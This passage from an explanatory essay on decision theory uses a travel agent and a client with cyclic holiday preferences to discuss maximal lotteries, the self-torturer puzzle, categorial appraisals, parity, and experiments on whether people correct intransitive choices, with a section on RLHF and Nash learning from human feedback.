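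So the case for the lottery depends on how the client feels about gambles, which can't be inferred from her six preferences. The Allais choices show that people often violate independence, but not that they violate it in the way Fishburn's theory describes. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for one version of SSB utility, in which a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to yield the better option.

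That version can produce new cycles. Suppose someone consistently ranks nine holidays from 9 (best) to 1 (worst), and compares three lotteries, each with equal chances of three holidays: 9, 4 and 2; 8, 6 and 1; and 7, 5 and 3. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The cycle does no harm if the agent can book holiday 9. But an agent who could offer her only these three lotteries, and no mixture of them, would again face a cycle.

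### What chance makes possible

Brandl and Brandt developed their results for groups of people, but we can apply them to one client by treating her criteria as voters. They start from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining several people's rankings into one. Arrow required that the group follow any unanimous preference and that its preference between two options not depend on how people rank the others. With three or more options, any rule that always meets both requirements and yields a consistent ranking makes one person a dictator.

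Brandl and Brandt allow lotteries and stop requiring transitivity. They show that exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's two conditions and treats everyone equally, provided that each person prefers the lottery more likely to give her the better option. The rule adds up everyone's SSB utilities, and its best outcomes are the maximal lotteries. If scenery, swimming and evenings out each count as one vote on the client's three holidays, every majority is two to one, so the majorities are equally strong and each holiday gets a probability of 1/3.

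A newer result concerns options that are nearly the same. Suppose the agent's brochure lists a second Alpine resort. The client likes it slightly less than the first, but it compares with everything else in the same way. The Copeland scores are now three each for the first resort and the city, and two each for the second resort and the beach. The beach has dropped out of the tie only because the brochure lists two resorts. If the agent drew lots among all four holidays with equal odds, he would send her to the Alps half the time instead of a third. A maximal lottery leaves the probabilities of the beach and the city unchanged.

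Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions, given some milder assumptions, such as that one extra voter can always break a tie. First, such near-copies don't affect the other options, and they divide their share of the probability according to how they compare with one another. Second, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Under the same milder assumptions, no rule that avoids chance can satisfy the second condition and also keep near-copies from affecting the other options, so an agent who cares about both must use a lottery.

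Maximal lotteries are also practical for long lists. The agent can compute one quickly by linear programming, whereas nobody knows a fast way to find Slater's nearest ranking. The lottery is often more selective than the top cycle. If coin tosses settle the comparisons on a long list, the top cycle usually includes every option, but Brandt reports that a maximal lottery gives a positive probability to only about half of them on average.

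### Where the strengths come from

The client has told the agent only which holiday she prefers in each pair, so he still needs to learn the strengths of her preferences. If her preferences fit SSB utility, he can find them by asking her about gambles. He first asks what chance of the Alps, with the city otherwise, would be as good as the beach for certain. If the strengths are 3 between the Alps and the beach and 2 between the beach and the city, she will answer 2/5, because 3 × 2/5 equals 2 × 3/5. Asked a similar question, she will say that a 1/4 chance of the beach, with the city otherwise, is as good as the Alps for certain. These two answers fix the ratios among all three strengths. They also imply that she will find the city for certain as good as a 2/3 chance of the Alps with the beach otherwise. If she disagrees, SSB utility doesn't describe her preferences and the agent has no reason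 to rely on the numbers.

Few travellers could answer such questions precisely. Repeating each question, as Maas and colleagues do, would be easier, but it measures how often she gives an answer rather than how strongly she feels. Someone offered $11 or $10 will take the $11 every time, even though she hardly cares about the extra dollar. Counting criteria has a similar flaw, since two criteria she barely cares about would outweigh one that matters a great deal to her.

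Errors in the strengths affect the two rules differently. Suppose the agent is sure of the strengths of 3 and 2, but can't tell whether the client prefers the city to the Alps by 1.9 or by 2.1. At 1.9 the Alps have the smallest worst defeat, and at 2.1 the city does. The same difference changes each probability in the maximal lottery by at most about two percentage points. An agent with only rough strengths can therefore be fairly confident about the lottery, but may choose the wrong holiday if he goes by the smallest worst defeat.

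### After the draw

The lottery gives the client one of the three holidays, and once the agent has drawn it, she will again prefer another. Before the draw, she had no better alternative to the lottery on balance, but that lasts only until she learns the result.

After the draw, the maximal lottery can leave her worse off than the simpler rule. If the agent books the Alps, she would have preferred the city by 1. Under the lottery, she would have preferred another option by 1 with probability 1/3, by 2 with probability 1/2 and by 3 with probability 1/6. The average is 11/6, nearly twice the margin for the Alps. An agent who wants to minimize her complaint about what she gets should therefore book the Alps.

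Brandl and Brandt argue that someone with cyclic preferences who can choose any mixture will pick her favourite and not be tempted to exchange it. This is more convincing for mixtures that don't require drawing lots. In their main example, 100 delegates disagree about four proposals for a national budget. Majorities prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10, while the fourth proposal loses heavily to two of these. The best mixture is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, and the country can spend its money in those proportions.

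The agent could divide time in the same way. On a twelve-night trip, the client could spend four nights in the Alps, two at the beach and six in the city. She would get all three, so she would have no unlucky result to regret. But this treats nights as interchangeable. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions rule out diminishing returns and options that are worth more together than apart. A client who needs a week in one place to relax would not want to split her trip, and she might prefer any of the three holidays on its own.

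### Keeping the booking or drawing lots

If the client already has a booking, the agent could keep it. This saves the cost of changing plans, and she would still prefer another holiday to whichever one he switched her to. But keeping the booking gives a great deal of power to whoever made it. If a website selected the beach by default, the agent would override her strongest preference just because of that default. If the default was to stay at home, her preferences give him a clear reason to change it.

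A draw with equal odds removes the influence of the default and prevents the agent from steering the client towards the holiday that pays him the most commission. Drawing lots is often justified as fair between people who have equal claims to something only one of them can have, but the Alps, the beach and the city have no such claims. The fairness argument would apply if the client had separate scenery, swimming and evenings selves that each deserved an equal chance, but these selves may be only a convenient way to represent her preferences.

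People may sometimes settle their own hard choices at random. Dutta (2020), in *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice*, models a person who makes easy comparisons before difficult ones. If she runs out of time, she picks with equal odds among the options she has not found inferior. An agent who draws lots for such a person does what she would have done herself. But her underlying preferences are consistent and she just hasn't finished comparing, so the model supports drawing lots for unfinished comparisons more than for cycles.

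Fairness therefore seems a weak reason for either policy when there is only one client. A better reason for a draw is that it keeps the agent's own interests out of the choice. He can also do that without a draw, by committing to the smallest-worst-defeat rule before he asks her how strong her preferences are. If he knows nothing about their strength, it is hard to do better than a draw among the three holidays, though keeping an existing booking is reasonable when changing it would be expensive.

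### Training language models on human comparisons

Maximal lotteries have become useful in training language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model can't represent a cycle of preferences because it gives each response a single score.

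*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that these cycles can also appear when developers combine the judgments of people who are each consistent. If one person ranked the holidays by scenery, another by swimming and a third by evenings out, majority votes could reproduce the client's cycle even though none of the three had one. The paper also shows that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the usual method ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, or by Copeland score if developers first reduce the data to majority votes.

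In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one response to another. They then train the language model towards a policy (a way of choosing responses) whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, this policy is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original.

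In one example from Munos and colleagues, a population has three groups, and each group has a strict preference about only one pair of three responses. The first group, 32% of the population, prefers the second response to the first. Another 34% prefer the first to the third, and the remaining 34% prefer the third to the second. The usual method produces the first response every time. If the first group grows to 34% and the others each shrink to 33%, it produces the second response every time. The policy that Munos and colleagues recommend gives each response a probability between 32% and 34% in both cases. They also tested their approach on summarising text, with another language model as the judge.

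Other researchers have extended the method. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports competitive results with a new training algorithm, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, which typically generate images. Halpern and colleagues also describe a theoretical advantage. They assume that people's answers follow a standard model of noisy choice, that each person makes one comparison, and that a number η measures how closely the answers track how much people value each response. When η is large, the best possible average welfare is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule that uses the same data can guarantee a lower factor. The usual method's worst-case factor is at least about η.

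This guarantee is about the average over many people, who may each get a different response and be satisfied with it. But the holiday client gets only one booking, and all the preferences in the cycle are hers.

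## Using coarse judgments and reasons instead of comparisons

Strengths of preference and lotteries both rely on the client's comparisons between holidays. But she can also judge a holiday by itself, for example as excellent or merely acceptable, and she usually has reasons for liking it. Some philosophers think a person should rely on these judgments when her comparisons form a cycle. They have developed this idea mainly through the earlier example of a cycle, in which a man takes money to increase his own pain.

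### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never go back. At the start of each week he may also try out any setting, after which the dial returns to where it was.

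At any setting, he can reason that the next one will feel no worse and will bring him another $10,000. This reasoning seems as good at setting 900 as at 0. If he follows it every week, he will reach 1,000 after about 19 years, with $10 million and so much pain that he would return all the money to switch the device off. White (2015) adds in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain needn't be intense at any one moment to ruin his life, because it never stops. The man also can't blame ignorance of how the last setting feels, since he could try it every week.

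Quinn thinks the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. White objects that this doesn't explain the mistake of a man who keeps advancing without ever making a plan, since he has no plan to break. White thinks even this man should follow a plan that would have been reasonable to make at the start. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman instead find the mistake in the whole series of choices. The man wants a reasonably comfortable life. That goal is vague, so no single step defeats it, but a thousand steps together do.

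A helper who could set the dial permanently would have a different problem. He could choose any of the 1,001 settings, but none is maximal, because the man prefers each setting to the one below it and prefers 0 to 1,000. All the settings are therefore in the top cycle, so a helper who discards only settings below the top cycle can't rule out even 1,000.

### Sorting the options into categories

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou thinks there is a good reason to rule it out. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she accepts that a rational person can have cyclic preferences, but denies that such a person may choose just any option in the cycle. In the chapter *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* (2023), she distinguishes *relational* appraisals, which compare options with one another, from *categorial* appraisals, which place an option in a category such as terrible, acceptable or excellent. Her principle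 is that, unless something unexpected happens, a person's choices shouldn't leave them with an option in a lower category than they could have reached.

The self-torturer may therefore stop at any excellent setting, although he would prefer the next one up. Whichever setting he stops at, he will prefer another, but he can still avoid ending with a terrible one.

The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single step takes him from a clearly excellent setting to one that clearly isn't. He would presumably prefer not to take a step that did. Because no single step does, Andreou applies her principle to the whole series of choices. A helper who sets the dial once can apply the principle more simply, by choosing a clearly excellent setting.

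For other choices, a helper could turn the principle into three steps:

1. Ask the client to put each option in a category, considering each by itself.
2. Keep only the options that are clearly in the highest category she has used for an available option.
3. If one of these is maximal among those that remain, choose it. Otherwise, use a further rule, such as strength of preference or a lottery.

Suppose the holiday client calls the Alps excellent, the beach and the city good, and staying at home poor. The agent books the Alps. He overrides her preference for the city over the Alps, but he can point out that she called the city only good. If the Alps sell out, the beach and the city share the highest remaining rating, and he books the beach because she prefers it to the city.

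Oddly, though, she prefers a good holiday to an excellent one. This will happen whenever she puts the members of a cycle in clearly different categories. She prefers the beach to the city, the Alps to the beach, and the city to the Alps. If she never preferred a holiday in a lower category, the category could only stay the same or rise as we went from the city to the beach, to the Alps, and back to the city. It couldn't rise, because we end where we began, so all three holidays would be in the same category.

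A borderline case makes the conflict less obvious. Suppose the beach is clearly excellent, the city is clearly only good, and the Alps are somewhere in between. She never prefers a clearly good holiday to a clearly excellent one, but she still moves from excellent to good in two steps, from the beach to the Alps and then to the city. The self-torturer makes the same kind of move in hundreds of steps.

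| How she judges the three holidays | What the agent books | Preference he overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Alps excellent, beach and city good | Alps | City over Alps |
| Beach excellent, Alps borderline, city good | Beach | Alps over beach |
| All three excellent | Not settled | Depends on the booking |

### Preferring an option that is not better

*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) sets out a simpler answer to the puzzle, given by defenders of standard decision theory. Suppose each step adds the same amount of pain, while each further $10,000 matters a little less to the man than the one before. At first the extra money outweighs the extra pain, but at some setting this reverses. The last setting before the reversal is the best, and a rational man wouldn't prefer the next. His preferences then don't form a cycle, and the settings he calls excellent are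 those near the best. Economists use the same reasoning to find the right level of pollution.

Budolfson also describes a case that makes this answer less convincing. The man starts at the setting he knows is best and gets a single offer of $10,000 to move up one setting. Since the extra pain seems insignificant compared with the money, it seems reasonable for him to prefer the move, even though he knows it will leave him slightly worse off overall.

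If that is right, a person can rationally prefer an option that is worse for her than the alternative. In *Better than* (2019), Andreou argues that "better than" may be acyclic even if rational preference isn't. In her later book, she says that if X is better than Y for someone, that person would be ill-advised to choose Y from any finite menu that includes X. As long as every finite menu contains something the person may rationally choose, this condition prevents "better than" from forming a cycle, for the same reason that "unambiguously better" can't form one.

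On this view, the travel agent shouldn't assume that the city is better for the client than the Alps just because she prefers it. At least one preference in her cycle must be for a holiday that isn't better than the alternative. Andreou concludes that judgments about what is better become more relevant to choice. If the agent knew that the Alps were better than the beach, he could rule out the beach whenever the Alps were available. Her preference for the Alps over the beach doesn't allow him to do that, because she also prefers the city to the Alps.

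Budolfson points out an apparent conflict in this position. It is supposedly rational for the self-torturer to prefer the next setting to the best one, yet he would be ill-advised to move to it even if it were his only alternative. Andreou argues that the two claims are compatible. Even if she is right, the agent still has to find out which holiday is better, and he can't tell this from the client's preferences.

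Her categories may not help the self-torturer either. Budolfson doubts that he could identify the excellent settings at the start. Trying a pain for a few minutes doesn't show what it is like to live with it for years, or how far great wealth would make up for it. Budolfson suggests the man go on until he can tell he has passed the best setting, then stop. A client who has visited the Alps, the beach and the city is in a much better position to judge, but one who has never skied may be guessing when she calls the Alps excellent.

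### How far preferences can go without categories

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, thinks Andreou gives up on preferences too soon. Andreou changes the standard theory in two ways, by adding categories and by judging whole series of choices. Thoma argues that the second change is enough to keep the self-torturer from reaching setting 1,000, if we use the right rule.

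Under Schwartz's rule he may still end at any setting, because all of them belong to one cycle. Thoma proposes instead that he consider every setting he could end up with and avoid any that another setting covers. Setting A covers setting B if he prefers A to B and also prefers A to every setting he likes less than B.

This can rule out most of the settings. Suppose he prefers the higher of any two settings that are at most 10 apart, and otherwise prefers whichever is closer to 300. He then always prefers the next setting up, and he prefers 0 to 1,000, as in the original case. Setting 1,000 beats only the ten settings just below it. Setting 300 beats all of those and 1,000 too, so it covers 1,000. Only settings 295 to 315 are uncovered. The man can therefore find a sensible stopping range from his comparisons alone, as long as he also compares settings that are far apart.

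Andreou argued that without categories, no setting in the cycle would be less permissible than another. She also thought it arbitrary to forbid the man one option because he prefers an alternative, while requiring him to accept another option that he also likes less than an alternative. Thoma replies that a covered option has a second fault, which is that the alternative he prefers to it also does at least as well against every other option.

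Covering doesn't help with the three holidays, since none of them covers another. Categories can single one out, but Thoma suspects that when they do more than covering does, the person's categories and preferences don't fit together and at least one of them is mistaken. The client who prefers a good city to the excellent Alps seems to be an example. The borderline case is harder to classify, because none of the client's preferences clearly contradicts her categories. But she can easily tell the Alps from the beach, so the agent could reasonably ask why she prefers a borderline holiday to a clearly excellent one.

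Thoma agrees with Andreou that preferences are not the final standard for a choice, but for a different reason. People usually consider the reasons for and against an option first and form a preference near the end, so they can get the preference wrong. Someone might prefer an option that is worse than another in one respect and no better in any. Under a theory that requires only that she satisfy her preferences, she should choose that option. Economists who try to reconstruct what a person would have preferred without her mistakes also assume that she has some deeper standard.

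This reason also counts against relying on categories, because a person forms them from the same considerations as her preferences and can make the same errors. She might carelessly call a week in the Alps excellent at $2,000 and only good at $1,900. Thoma therefore treats both preferences and categories as useful but fallible summaries of *partial attitudes*, which are a person's attitudes to particular features of an option, such as its price or how much pain it involves.

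### Asking for the reasons

An agent who accepts this should ask the client what she likes about each holiday. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a similar change for AI systems, on the grounds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Knowing the client's reasons helps the agent judge new options. If he knows that she wants to swim, and not just that she prefers the beach, he can judge a lake hotel she has never mentioned.

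The paper models a decision in three stages, which it calls *Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide*. The person first judges the options separately by each value that matters to her. She then weighs these judgments against one another, as far as she can, to form preferences. Finally, she chooses an action using these preferences, which may leave some options unranked.

The holiday client's cycle can arise at the second stage if she prefers whichever holiday wins on two of her three criteria (scenery, swimming and evenings out). If she says that swimming matters more on this trip than the other two together, the agent can rank the beach first, then the city, then the Alps. He overrides her preference for the Alps over the beach, and he can explain that it came from giving swimming the same weight as each of the other two criteria, which she cares about less.

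He can't do this if she has no such weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may understand both options perfectly and still have no way to trade one value against the other. If he supplied the weights for her, he would be choosing by his own values.

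The paper's larger proposal is that an AI assistant should aim to do what a good assistant would do, and that the people affected should agree on what this means. A travel agent, for example, should find out what his client wants, tell her about a better price, and not steer her towards the holiday that pays him most. These standards give him reason not to leave her at home and to tell her about the cycle in her preferences. They give him much less guidance on whether to book the Alps or the beach, unless there is an agreed convention for such cases, for example that an agent in doubt books whichever holiday the client can cancel.

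### When the whole cycle falls in one category

Suppose the client calls the Alps, the beach and the city all excellent. The agent can then use her categories to rule out staying at home, but he could already do that with the top cycle.

He might ask her for finer judgments, such as marks out of 100. But once the marks differ, she will prefer at least one holiday to another with a higher mark, for the same reason as before. So marks that fit all her preferences can't help him choose. To use marks that differ, he would need a reason to trust them more than the preference they contradict. He can't assume they are more reliable, since Thoma is right that people can err about both.

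Andreou adds that, within a category, a person shouldn't end up with an option that differs from another available one only by being worse in a single respect. The agent should therefore not book the Alps at $2,000 if the identical trip is available at $1,900, even if both are excellent. The principle also rules out paying to go round a cycle of options and end up back at the start, which is a risk when choices repeat. But the principle doesn't help him choose among the Alps, the beach and the city, because they differ in many ways.

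The agent could reply that he needs no further reason, because every remaining booking is excellent. This seems enough for a holiday, but it may not satisfy someone making a more important choice. *Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann, 2023) describes a student, Sophie, who must choose her main subject. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose only once, so there is no series of choices that could leave her worse off. But she wants to justify the choice to herself, and whichever subject she picks, she prefers another. She could consider only two subjects and take the one she prefers, but she would be ignoring something she considers relevant.

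Sandmann calls Sophie *provisionally* undecided if she can find a way to settle her choice that satisfies her. She might discover that she likes mathematics more than any of the three. She might learn that a philosophy degree includes the philosophy of physics, and so come to prefer philosophy to physics. Or she might stop asking for a subject that no other beats and accept one that is good enough, which is in effect what a helper does when he chooses by category. If none of these satisfies her, she is *solidly* undecided.

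Drawing lots with equal odds would give Sophie a subject, but she may still feel that she has no justification for studying it. Sandmann treats choosing and justifying the choice as separate problems. A helper can choose for her by booking something or enrolling her in it, but telling her that the options are all excellent won't justify the choice to her if she doesn't accept that standard.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has another account of why reasons can run out. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with a diner who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, adding whipped cream, which improves the pie, should make it tastier than the sorbet. Yet she may still find neither tastier, so the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang concludes that the desserts are *on a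 par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She doesn't think the diner is missing information, since the diner has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to her. Nor does she think the desserts are impossible to compare, because people can reach rational decisions in such cases.

Parity isn't transitive. The pie with cream can be on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet on a par with the plain pie, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. This is not a preference cycle, because the only strict preference is for the pie with cream over the plain pie. A helper can rule out the plain pie and serve either of the others.

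Parity might explain how the holiday client came to have her preferences, even though they are strict and so she isn't simply reporting that the holidays are on a par. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one by committing to it. The client may have committed to skiing when she compared the Alps with the beach, to swimming when she compared the beach with the city, and to evenings out when she compared the city with the Alps. Each preference would then be sincere, and none would be a mistake about which holiday is better. But the agent lacks a single commitment that covers all three.

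Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve choices between options on a par, because only people can make such commitments. It is plausible that AI cannot, if this means that no calculation will reveal a right answer. But the claim that it should not seems too strong for small choices. A diner who can't decide may be happy for someone else to pick her dessert, and asking them to pick is her own decision. The claim is more persuasive for a choice like Sophie's, where she would have to live for years with a commitment that someone else made for her.

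## Showing the person the conflict and leaving the choice to them

The travel agent can tell the client about the cycle and let her choose, without committing her to anything. One reason to do this is that some researchers expect a person who sees her conflicting preferences side by side to notice a mistake and correct it herself. Another comes from the economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, who thinks nobody needs to find her true preferences and that a helper should give her more to choose from instead.

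### Whether people correct a cycle when they see it

Over lunch in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices between lotteries, and Savage's answers violated his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, Savage reversed one of them, and he wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error."

Other people were harder to persuade. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind and arguments for the principle Savage followed, which is close to the independence axiom. The violations persisted. In a second experiment, participants read an argument for each side before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, yet in the Allais problem most chose as the principle requires. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), Humphrey and Kruse tried such arguments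 on 147 people who chose for real money, and the violations again persisted.

People seem readier to correct a preference cycle, which violates transitivity, than a violation of independence. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, describe a 1969 experiment in which Tversky's students often made intransitive choices but endorsed transitivity once he pointed out the inconsistency.

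In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants, mostly students, which rules they wanted to follow before showing them that they had broken one. Each rule was offered as a procedure that could choose for them. Under transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get A over C. Participants could also pick the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity would give them C over A instead, which is the holiday client's pattern. Of the participants, 83% picked transitivity and 11% picked its opposite.

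Participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and 43% of those who had picked the transitivity rule broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule next to the choices that broke it. These participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule the participant had picked | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
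|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or made new choices that still broke the rule. People changed their choices to fit transitivity two thirds of the time and never changed them to fit its opposite, although these figures rest on few violations. For independence the gap was small, and in a follow-up with 500 people online there was none. Participants there changed their choices 31% of the time for both independence and its opposite.

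Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, analysed the same laboratory data one rule at a time. They found a reliable difference between a rule and its opposite only for transitivity and for *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that someone who chooses X from three options should also choose X when one of the others is removed. The client who chose the Alps from the full menu, but the city when only those two were available, breaks this second rule. In a new online test of the second rule with 451 people, participants changed their choices to fit it in 21% of their violations on average, and to fit its opposite in 7%. The difference appeared again, but the laboratory figure for the rule had been 78%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the setting.

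Bayle and colleagues also point out that in two of the three transitivity tests, one lottery was clearly the best. Anyone who broke transitivity there had probably been careless, and people will readily correct a careless answer. None of the holiday client's options is clearly the best, so she may be less willing to change her mind.

### Ranking the options on request

Benjamin and colleagues studied harder choices by asking 596 Cornell students to compare five hypothetical retirement investment plans, two at a time. Whenever a student's choices formed a cycle, the computer displayed those plans together and asked whether the student would like to rank them. A box underneath let the student decline.

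Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, cycles fell from 38% of those possible in their first answers to 5% at the end. They ranked the plans in 73% of the 591 cases. Ranking the plans automatically removes a cycle, so a student who wanted to keep one had to refuse to rank them. The result shows that most people will give a ranking when asked, but it is weaker evidence that they thought their earlier choices were wrong.

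The cycles also came back. The students averaged 1.1 cycles each, out of a possible three, when they started, 0.1 at the end of the first session, and 0.8 in their fresh answers in the second session. Most of them faced different sums of money the second time, so they couldn't repeat their corrected answers, but they hadn't learned to avoid cycles either. The revisions were not arbitrary, since students' choices in the two sessions agreed slightly more often after revision (72% of the time) than before it (68%).

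The students also corrected other inconsistencies, mainly different answers to the same choice shown in different formats. These fell from 22% to 8% of those possible. But students kept breaking the rule that a choice shouldn't depend on a safe option the person has already turned down. They broke it about 14% of the time at both the start and the end, and some may simply have disagreed with it.

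### People who keep their cycles

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about transitivity. They suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the standard rules look good by listing them beside absurd ones. They also object that only people who had first picked a rule got a chance to revise. In their own experiment, 237 participants saw only the standard rules. Everyone then reviewed all the choices relevant to each rule on one screen, whether or not the choices conflicted.

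Some of the lotteries gave people a reason to have a cycle. In this set, a single draw determines what all three lotteries pay:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret might choose Q over P, because P could leave her with €5 when Q would have paid €14. She might choose R over Q, because Q could leave her with €3 when R would have paid €9. And she might choose P over R, because R could leave her with €9 when P would have paid €24. Seeing the three comparisons together wouldn't necessarily change her mind, since she has a reason for each choice.

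About 28% of participants broke transitivity. Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not wanting it, and a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and changed their choices to fit it. Of the violations that clearly fit one definition, 73% were intentional. In another group of 112 people, who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, 83% of such violations were intentional.

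The share of violations that count as intentional depends heavily on which participants are included. Among those who had picked transitivity at the outset, only 43% of the clear cases were intentional. Someone who never picked the rule and then clicked through the review without changing anything also counts as an intentional violator, though she may just have been tired. Still, both experiments found some people who wanted to correct their choices and some who didn't. An agent who has just discovered a cycle in a client's preferences can't tell which kind of client she is, so he has good reason to ask.

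### Correction or compliance

A person may revise her preferences only because she thinks the researcher wants her to. A client could similarly take her travel agent's question as a hint that she has got something wrong.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for the opposite of transitivity are evidence against the explanation that participants were merely obeying, because obedient participants would have changed their choices to fit that rule too. Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed these 2% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent pairs. But this check covered only differences between formats. Benjamin and colleagues never asked students to re-rank plans they had already ranked consistently, so the check provides little evidence about cycles.

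Compliance remains a serious worry for the independence axiom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. People who scored above average did the two about equally often. Perhaps those who found the problem harder were more inclined to trust the rule.

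Even when a person sincerely revises a preference, the new one may not be one she had all along. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had made their answers consistent across formats. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, but in 38% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The agent can act on a new preference just as well as on an old one if the client formed it herself, but if his question pushed her towards it, he has made the choice for her.

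### What to show the client

The agent can steer the client most easily by questioning only one of her preferences. If he asks whether she really prefers the city to the Alps, and she drops that preference, her ranking puts the Alps first. He could have got her to choose the beach or the city by questioning a different preference.

| Preference she gives up | Ranking that results | Holiday he books |
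|---|---|---|
| City over Alps | Alps, beach, city | Alps |
| Alps over beach | Beach, city, Alps | Beach |
| Beach over city | City, Alps, beach | City |

The agent should therefore show her all three comparisons at once and tell her which ranking results from changing each one. These are the three rankings that tied as nearest when he tried to repair her preferences. He had no reason to pick one of them, but she might have one. If he asks the questions one by one instead, their order can determine the result, as a later section explains.

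The layout matters too, because a list puts one holiday at the top. The agent could instead draw the three in a triangle, with an arrow from each to the one she likes less. Benjamin and colleagues varied at random which plan appeared on the left. The agent can likewise choose at random which holiday goes at each corner, particularly if one pays him a higher commission.

He should also show her the reasons for her preferences. If she sees only that they break a rule, she has a reason to change them but no reason to keep them. Herweg and colleagues laid out the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret. For the holidays, he could list how the Alps, the beach and the city compare on scenery, swimming and evenings out. She may then notice that she cares most about swimming, or find that each preference still makes sense to her.

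Finally, the client needs to be able to keep her preferences as they are without embarrassment. Just before the students made their first choices, Benjamin and colleagues told them about a game-show winner who preferred the first pile of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. About 54% said they could imagine feeling that way. The agent could likewise tell the client that such preferences are not unusual, and offer to draw lots if she would rather not rank the holidays. He can't make the question perfectly neutral, because raising the conflict suggests that it might need fixing. If she does rank the holidays, he can show her the ranking and ask her to confirm it before he books anything.

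### Giving her more to choose from

Sugden's proposal doesn't depend on whether the client revises anything. His *opportunity criterion*, which he set out in 2004, ranks arrangements by what they let people choose instead of by how well they satisfy people's preferences. For a single person choosing from a menu, menu M gives her more opportunity than menu N if M contains everything in N and at least one other option. If each menu contains an option that the other lacks, the criterion doesn't rank them.

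A menu of the Alps, the beach and the city therefore gives the holiday client more opportunity than one with only the Alps and the beach, even though her preferences form a cycle only on the longer menu. The criterion doesn't rank a menu of the Alps and the beach against a menu of the beach and the city. Adding the option of staying at home also increases her opportunity, although she prefers all three holidays to it. Every other approach so far gives the agent a reason to rule out home, but Sugden would have him leave it on the menu and trust her not to choose it.

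This ranking of menus can't form a cycle, whatever the client's preferences, because if M contains all of N and N contains all of a third menu, M contains all of the third menu too. But it leaves many pairs of menus unranked. The agent could offer her 15 menus drawn from the Alps, the beach, the city and home, and the criterion ranks 50 of the 105 pairs.

Sugden counts opportunities because a person can want to be free to get whatever she turns out to want, without knowing in advance what that will be or having consistent preferences. If she takes the Alps today and would have taken the city tomorrow, both choices are hers, and she doesn't need an adviser to decide which one reflects her real self. So the agent doesn't have to explain her cycle or distinguish her mistakes from her preferences. He can help by finding more holidays, negotiating lower prices and keeping her options open for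 longer.

Leaving the choice to the client avoids most of the difficulties with repair, but it also changes the task. She asked the agent to book a holiday, and he can't use the opportunity criterion to decide which one. Someone who accepts the criterion could answer that being able to hand the decision to an agent is itself an opportunity, and that the client should have it. But once she hands the decision over, the agent needs one of the other methods to make it.

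### When the client can't choose, or would rather not

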